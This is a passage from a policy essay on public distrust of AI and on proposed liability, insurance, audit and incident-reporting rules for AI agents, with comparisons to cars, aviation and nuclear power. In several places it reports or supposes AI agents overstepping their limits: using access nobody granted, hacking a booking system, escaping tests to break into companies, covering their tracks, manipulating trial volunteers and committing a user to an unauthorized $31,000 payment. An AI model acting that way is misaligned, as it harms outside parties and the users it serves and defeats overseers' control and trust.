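Americans grew more tolerant of cars as they bought more of them. Wider use of AI has not made them more tolerant of it so far. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, up 11 points in a year, when the poll also found that more people were using AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, and that people who use AI worry about it too. The trend is less clear over a longer period. Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023.

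People also know whom they would blame. After the break-ins during tests, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible for such incidents.

| Most responsible | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems the AI entered | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

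In the same poll, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage by their AI, and only 24% favored self-regulation. American attitudes look similar. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 55% thought slowing AI down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

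Lawyers have good reason to act on this distrust, because a rich defendant is more worth suing than a driver with $25,000 of insurance. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. In The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, Gabriel Weil predicts that judges will want to find companies liable if a chatbot does something that would be illegal for a person.

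But polls are a weak guide to what people will do. In Cincinnati, three times as many people signed the petition for speed governors as later voted for the ordinance. Most of these polls also asked about AI in general, which people associate with lost jobs as well as accidents. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Many Americans felt roughly the same way about cars in 1923.

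Victims may not be compensated even when people are angry at the company that harmed them. Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Victims would then have to prove negligence while people still disagree about what careful testing involves.

### Why some tolerance could be right

An AI agent that checks a hospital's prescriptions might prevent 100 serious errors a year and cause five new ones. The five patients it harmed could sue, but the 100 it protected wouldn't know it had helped them. If the hospital switched it off because of lawsuits, 95 more patients a year would suffer a serious error. Automated cars may already be an example of this, since Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, thinks people will accept a death caused by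 one of its cars. "I think that society will", she said, according to Futurism. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but accepting such a death could be reasonable if the cars prevented many others.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* warns that American courts have already made this mistake with other products. It argues that the expansion of liability in the mid-twentieth century drove vaccine makers out of the market, almost closed daycare centers, and helped push up malpractice premiums by 30% a year around 1980. Its evidence on vaccines is the most relevant to AI, because vaccines prevent far more illness than they cause. But the essay tries to link liability to a wide range of American problems since 1971, and it concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved.

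Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects to special laws for new technology. He thinks ordinary tort law, which already makes careless companies pay, can deal with AI. In his view, people repeatedly marvel at an invention, panic and then pass bad laws, which established companies help to write. His examples include printing, comic books and elevators. Cars are a harder case for his theory, because people who feared them in 1920 were right that they would kill an enormous number of Americans.

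The prescription example is consistent with compensating the five injured patients. If the hospital would otherwise have had to compensate 100, it would still save money. In general, the maker of a technology that does much more good than harm should be able to pay for the harm. The exceptions are when most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the company, as with vaccines, or when awards are so unpredictable that insurers withdraw. Even then, the law can protect the maker and still provide for victims. In 1986 Congress set up a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault.

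### Aviation

People have not come to treat plane crashes as normal, even though flying has become part of everyday life. U.S. airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. More than half a million Americans died on the roads in those years.

After a plane crash, the NTSB recovers the flight recorders, publishes the cause and recommends changes. Lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, which makes it easier for people to cooperate. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and usually avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional. Walker and colleagues contrast this with attitudes to driving. They say regulators ground planes until airlines can apply the lessons of a crash, while people treat road deaths as unavoidable.

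Regulators do not always ground planes soon enough. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. American regulators estimated that its flight-control software could cause about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but they let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX only after a second one crashed in Ethiopia five months later and killed 157 people.

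Large incidents involving AI agents resemble plane crashes in several ways. Agents have few developers, their software can keep detailed records, and a flaw in one copy is usually in all of them. But no agency investigates agents as the NTSB investigates planes, and developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes an airliner. Investigating each crash in depth also depends on crashes being rare. Investigators can spend a year on one plane, but they could not do that for every deleted database if agents deleted 100 a day.

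### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the better comparison for harm so large that no single company could pay for it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant must carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Above that, the companies owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. In return, the companies give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

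Ana's $25,000 policy also limits what a victim can collect in practice, but the nuclear limit is hundreds of thousands of times higher. Because every owner pays for a bad accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The limit may still be too low, since compensation for the Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost several times the whole American pool.

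The law did not make people comfortable with nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, American companies ordered almost no new reactors for decades, because of both public fear and high construction costs. Yet coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so public fear does not always make people safer.

AI developers could share the cost of a catastrophe in a similar way, since there are few of them. It would be harder to include everyone who can cause one, because the government knows where every reactor is but not who is running a downloaded model.

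### Which harms resemble which precedent

| Harm by an AI system | Closest precedent | Likely response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One user's agent deletes a neighbor's files | Ordinary crashes | A small payment or none, and little lasting blame |
| A faulty update harms thousands of customers at once | The General Motors ignition switch | Lawsuits against the developer, and a repair |
| Agents escape a test and break into other companies | Plane crashes, if outsiders can get the records | Strong blame and an investigation |
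| An agent shuts down hospitals across a region | A nuclear accident | Losses beyond any company's means, and a government rescue |
| An automated system wrongly refuses people care | None of these | Many victims never learn what happened |

People will probably come to tolerate the small, scattered losses that AI agents cause. Gifford argues that American law's treatment of a new technology depends on how often and how badly it injures people, how hard the claims are to prove, and how useful the technology seems. When claims are frequent but small compared with the trouble of proving them, he expects limited payments without proof of fault, as with routine car claims. Many losses from agents fit that description. Ideally, companies would refund them quickly, but customers are more likely to bear them where contracts protect the supplier.

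Large harms are much less likely to become normal. They have many victims at once, a rich defendant and usually an obvious cause, and the public already distrusts AI companies. But if AI becomes important enough to the economy, judges and legislators could protect those companies, as Gifford thinks judges protected the railroads.

Tolerating the small losses could also make the large ones more likely. The agents in the PocketOS and Hugging Face incidents did very different amounts of damage, but both used access that nobody had meant them to have. Airlines study near misses because a harmless mistake and a fatal one often have the same cause. If companies write off small losses without investigating them, they will miss warnings that could have prevented much larger ones.

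## Liability, insurance and reporting rules that could prevent it

Legislators can still decide who pays for harm caused by AI agents, and who investigates it, before agents are as common as cars. With cars, they waited until millions of Americans were driving. Most American proposals for AI are still bills or drafts, and any bill Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in early January 2027.

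### Product liability

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products. Victims and attorneys general could sue a developer in federal court for a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and able to pay.

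After *MacPherson*, American courts took another half-century to decide that carmakers had to account for crashes when designing cars. The bill would spare people harmed by AI a similar wait for courts to decide whether an AI system is a product, which few judges have yet ruled on.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That seems exaggerated, since carmakers have faced similar legal claims since *Larsen* and still sell millions of cars. The lawyer and blogger Bexis (2025) objects more narrowly that the bill's findings appear to refer to the chatbot lawsuits, although no court had yet decided who was liable in them. The bill would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. That is unfair to a developer that can no longer change what it released, but Congress could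 remove the clause without weakening the rest of the bill.

A bigger weakness is that victims would still have to prove a defect, and the developer usually holds the evidence. A new European Union product liability directive, which member states have until December 9, 2026 to write into national law, deals with this more directly. It makes companies liable for defective software, including AI, whether or not they were careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or when the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Under such a rule, General Motors would have gained much less by changing its ignition switch without changing the part number.

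But the directive covers only some losses. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that they did not use for work. The supplier whose only copy of a contract disappeared would get nothing, and neither would a company in PocketOS's position. The directive therefore suits the harm caused by cars better than most of the harm AI agents have caused so far. A developer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That could be a large loophole for software whose behavior nobody fully understands.

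The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the people left out. It would have covered ordinary negligence claims against users and deployers as well as developers, for any loss that national law recognized. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused what the AI did. Critics thought the proposal duplicated the product liability directive, which was partly true for injuries but not for business losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that loses its data must still rely on the ordinary law of its country.

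### Criminal liability for hacking

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which now generally requires proof that someone intended the break-in. According to the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an agent's operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Murphy said that executives could go to jail.

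Prosecutors almost never charged the people who designed dangerous cars, partly because they could not show what any one person knew. The words "should have known" would help with this, and would give developers less reason to keep few logs or avoid testing, since ignorance would no longer be a complete defense. Operators would still have that defense, because their liability depends on what they actually knew.

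However, any developer of a good coding model should know that it can hack, so in practice a developer's guilt would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. That test is close to ordinary negligence. American law seldom sends people to prison for ordinary negligence, and New York's highest court would not do so even for Brett Cabrera, who drove at 70 mph into a curve marked 40 mph. Congress could reserve prison for people who knew of the danger and fine companies in other cases.

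Several Republicans object for a different reason. At a hearing on September 30, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). American companies could lose ground to China if only they have to pay. Congress can reduce this risk by applying the same rules to foreign companies that do business in the United States. The AI LEAD Act would do this by requiring foreign developers to name an American representative who can receive lawsuits, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section guide to the bill.

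### Strict liability

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Under the draft, developers would have to pay for harm their agents cause even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The supplier is a third party because he never signed a contract with anyone who built or used the agent.

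Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned of gaps in the hacking laws, argues for strict liability with an example from driving. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether his trip was worth the risk to other people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether a developer ran the standard tests, but not whether it should have released the model. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm even if it had run those tests, so it would have to consider for itself whether to release the model.

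Weil thinks judges could make this change without Congress by treating the development of the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, like blasting. Driving is not subject to strict liability because almost everyone drives, so judges who followed Weil would have to distinguish building these models, which only a few companies do, from using an agent, which millions of people do. A statute like Trahan's would avoid this problem.

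One objection to liability is that developers would release fewer useful products. Weil replies that liability would slow a company down only when the harm it expected to cause began to rival the benefits, and that it should slow down then. His reply is strongest when customers pay for the benefits, and weaker when a model helps many people who pay the developer little or nothing.

Proposals differ on which harms strict liability should cover. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested it to the senators for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI cyberattack. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, would apply it only to catastrophes. These limits make the proposals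 easier to pass, but they leave out most of the victims so far. Strict liability may help people with small losses even more than people with large ones. If experts would charge $100,000 to explain why an agent deleted $20,000 worth of records, a rule that requires proof of carelessness leaves the owner with no practical claim.

### Weil's charge for near misses

Strict liability does little to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, because the developer doesn't pay for harm beyond what it and its insurers can cover. Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse.

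He imagines an agent that recruits patients for a drug trial. It struggles to find volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Suppose their losses come to $10 million, and experts expect one catastrophe that kills a million people for every 1,000 incidents like this one. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $13.7 million per life, the catastrophe would cost $13.7 trillion. Dividing that among the 1,000 incidents gives punitive damages of $13.7 billion for each.

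His proposal amounts to the formula D = H ÷ N, where D is the punitive damages for one near miss, H is the harm from the catastrophe, and N is the number of near misses for each catastrophe. The formula works only if the company can pay D. The table assumes that any company and its insurers could pay at most $20 billion.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages due for each | Share the company could pay |
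| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $13.7 billion | 100% |
| 100 | $137 billion | 15% |
| 10 | $1.37 trillion | 1.5% |

Weil acknowledges this limit. With 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. They are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten warnings per catastrophe. If warnings turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as for drugs.

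Weil's idea has the same advantage as drunk-driving laws, which punish people for the risk they took even when nobody is hurt. But nobody can measure N for a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert said 1,000 the bill would be $13.7 billion, and if another said 10,000 it would be $1.37 billion. American courts would probably also reject the result, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, and in this example they are 1,370 times the compensation. Weil hopes that researchers will learn to estimate such risks better. Until they do, a legislature could set fixed fines for specified failures, such as letting an agent escape from a test, which would be cruder but more predictable.

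A charge on near misses also gives companies a strong reason to hide them. Cruise tried to hide part of one crash when far less money was at stake. Any version of Weil's plan should therefore charge companies much less for incidents they report promptly and much more for incidents they conceal.

### Existing law, new rules and protection for developers

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law, which Treasury Secretary Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

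Ohm told the senators that the common law, which judges develop through rulings, is flexible enough for new technology, although he also wants new statutes. Judges did eventually hold carmakers liable for their designs without waiting for Congress. But *Larsen* came 60 years after the first Model T, and a victim's rights depended on which court heard the case. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it is still unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

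The administration has also asked Congress to limit liability. The Fulcrum reports that its March 2026 legislative framework would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and would have Congress avoid open-ended liability. This can be consistent with Bessent's position if developers pay only for what their agents do on their own. However, many cases will involve both a user's request and the agent's own decisions. The Australian user made a harmless request for a place in a fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system on its own initiative.

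Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. Developers would have to disclose how their systems work, and would lose the protection if they behaved recklessly, according to NBC News. Professionals can check an AI's answer better than most people can, but a developer can still foresee that a busy doctor will sometimes miss a wrong one. The bill would therefore repeat the flaw in early car crash law, which held drivers liable and ignored how cars were designed.

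A draft by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn would instead require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a similar duty in September, along with a power to block unsafe models. But their draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress overrides the states, it should at least preserve victims' right to sue, as it did in the 1966 car safety law. A June 2026 House draft would do that by keeping product liability and other common-law claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).

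| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025, apparently not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026, apparently not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft |
| Lummis's bill to protect developers | Introduced in 2025, apparently not passed |
| Blackburn's duty of care | Discussion draft |
| EU product liability directive | Due in national law by December 9 |
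| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn |

Reports differ on whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to.

New liability laws have become more likely. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). But Trump can veto what they pass, and the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor because Durbin is retiring. A bill with Republican support, like Hawley and Murphy's, probably has the best chance.

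### Insurance

People harmed by a company's AI agent will often depend on the company's insurance, as car crash victims depend on the driver's, but insurers have become less willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to the general liability policies that businesses buy. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a broader, "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. A small firm could therefore run an agent for years without realizing that its policy does not cover damage the agent causes.

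Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a single agent's error if it hit 10,000 companies at the same time. Car insurers rarely face this problem, because one driver's mistake does not make thousands of others crash.

Specialist policies have begun to fill the gap. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover from Lloyd's of London underwriters for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial test. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded the same year, tests agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. One weakness of car insurance is that an adjuster can settle a claim without deciding what caused the crash. Policies that pay only for a drop in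 performance could avoid this, because the insurer has to measure how the agent behaved. But they could also leave victims unpaid if the agent was unreliable from the start, since its performance would not have dropped.

Nobody has to buy such a policy. The European Parliament proposed in 2020 that operators of high-risk AI should carry compulsory insurance, with liability of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other serious losses. The Commission left this out of its 2022 proposal. Weil also favors an insurance requirement, with the amount based on the most harm a system was likely to do.

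An insurance policy's limit on total payouts would matter more for agents than for cars. Suppose a faulty update to a bookkeeping agent destroys records at 1,000 firms, which lose $20,000 each. Cover of $25,000 per victim, the common minimum for car injuries, would be enough for each firm, but a business policy usually also limits total payouts for the year. If that limit is $1 million, each firm gets $1,000, or 5% of its loss. A useful minimum would therefore rise with the number of customers and with what the agent can do. An agent that drafts emails needs much less cover than one that can delete databases or move money. The minimum should also keep up with prices, which the Massachusetts minimum for drivers has not done.

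Insurers could price the risk of agents more accurately than they long priced the risk of drivers. They can see from an agent's logs how often it asks before deleting something, and from its settings what it is allowed to access. A company that removed an unnecessary permission could get a discount the same month, without waiting years for its claims record to improve. To help find the causes of harm, the law could require insurers to send an investigator a short account of every claim they pay, including those they settle without admitting fault.

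If insurers refused to sell the required cover, compulsory insurance would in effect ban agents, and small companies would suffer first. Lawmakers could require developers and companies that sell agents to buy it, but not ordinary users. Losses too large for any insurer would need a shared pool like the one for nuclear plants. Weil opposes capping liability as the nuclear scheme does, because he thinks that approach compensates victims but does little to prevent catastrophes. He is right that a cap weakens deterrence, but victims still need a fund that can pay them, and lawmakers can set one up without capping what a careless company owes.

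Some harm will come from downloaded models that nobody can trace. Since 1946, Britain has had a Motor Insurers' Bureau, funded by insurers, which now pays victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. A levy on AI insurance could pay for a similar fund for victims of untraceable AI models.

### Incident reports, audits and an independent investigator

None of these payments would show why an agent had permission to delete the files. In aviation and car safety, investigators depend on companies reporting what went wrong. Three states have passed laws requiring AI developers to do the same. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois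 law takes effect at the same time.

The California law defines critical incidents narrowly. It mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, plus cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody but might still qualify, because the agents reportedly tried to cover their tracks. The deletion at PocketOS almost certainly would not qualify. A law meant to help regulators learn from near misses would also collect short reports on smaller incidents.

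The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. General Motors paid $35 million for failing to report its ignition switch defect.

Audits could catch problems before anyone is hurt. Six large companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which means no court can enforce them. The Illinois law will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises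 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the results and giving auditors better access would help. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which qualified outsiders get the same access as employees while a model is still in development. The recommendation is sensible, although his company could profit from it. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and an outsider with access to OpenAI's logs might have noticed it earlier.

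After an incident, investigators need complete, unaltered evidence from the company. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would also have to preserve the model and the records of what it did, according to Lieu's office. Like an airliner's flight recorder, these records would help investigators reconstruct what happened.

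In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called for a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. The closest the United States has come to one was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together officials and private experts to study major hacks. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but its 2024 report concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email service. The administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A new board would need strong powers to demand records, since California says it got little from OpenAI even with subpoenas.

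To encourage companies to cooperate, Congress could bar the use of the board's conclusions in damages claims, as it does with the NTSB's. Victims could still prove the same facts themselves. For common incidents such as deleted databases, the board could count every case but have investigators study only some closely. Fatal car crashes are handled this way, with NHTSA keeping the count.

### Dividing the bill

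Several companies and a user are usually responsible for an agent, so victims may have to sue people who cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran the mock-juror experiment, propose joint liability for deployers. The deployer would owe all the damages except the victim's own share, and could try to recover the user's share from them. The table applies this to the author who lost $100,000 in the leaked-manuscript case, again assuming that the editor who uploaded her novel has no money.

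| Juror | Author collects if each pays only its own share | Author collects if the deployer is jointly liable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P167 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint liability protects the author if the editor cannot pay, but it does not fully protect her from a juror like P033, who shifted part of the AI's blame onto her. Judges could reduce that problem by telling jurors to treat the AI's conduct as the deployer's own.

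The deployer could fairly complain that it would pay $75,000 when P033 thought it was only 30% responsible. In 1977, American legal experts drafted a model law on comparative fault that offers a compromise. It divides an unpaid share among everyone else who was at fault, including the victim. The deployer and the author would then each cover part of the editor's $45,000, and the author would collect about $55,000. That is fairer between two careless parties, but the author would have to cover part of the loss from a system that the deployer chose to sell and could have insured.

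The deployer may also be a small business that built its service on a large developer's AI model. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable to the victim, and divide the cost among them by how much each contributed to the harm. It would also cancel contracts in which the largest developers shift their liability to smaller companies.

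Courts would still need a way to decide what each party contributed. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests using the log of the exchange between user and agent to find the point at which the agent went beyond the task the user had authorized. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay about $31,000 for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorized the outreach but had not been asked about the sponsorship. Yao expects a reasonably designed agent to check its limits, ask for confirmation and keep records that investigators can use. The method fails if the company loses or withholds the log, so it needs something like the European rule that counts missing evidence against the company.

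### How directly each measure works

| Measure | Payment | Blame | Repair of causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Direct | Weak | Indirect, through cost |
| Joint liability of deployers | Direct, if the deployer can pay | Weak | Indirect, through cost |
| Product liability | Slower, because victims must show a defect | Direct | Indirect, through evidence and cost |
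| Punitive damages for near misses | More than the victims lost | Direct | Indirect, but strong if courts can set the amount |
| Criminal liability for hacking | Little | Direct | Weak |
| Investigation and incident reports | None, though the facts can help a claim | Indirect | Direct |
| Audits | None | Indirect | Direct, before any harm |

Strict liability with compulsory insurance ranks first for compensating victims, because they don't have to prove carelessness and the insurance provides the money. Joint liability ranks second and product liability third.

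Criminal liability is the most direct way to put blame on the people who made the dangerous choice, but prosecutors would rarely use it. Product liability would probably matter more in practice, because any victim with a large enough loss can bring a claim.

An independent investigator with access to the records is more useful for repairing the causes of harm than audits, which can miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Incident reports are the least useful of the three on their own, but the investigator needs them. An investigator can only recommend repairs, so someone else needs the power to order them. NHTSA can order a recall, for example, and California took Waymo off the freeways.
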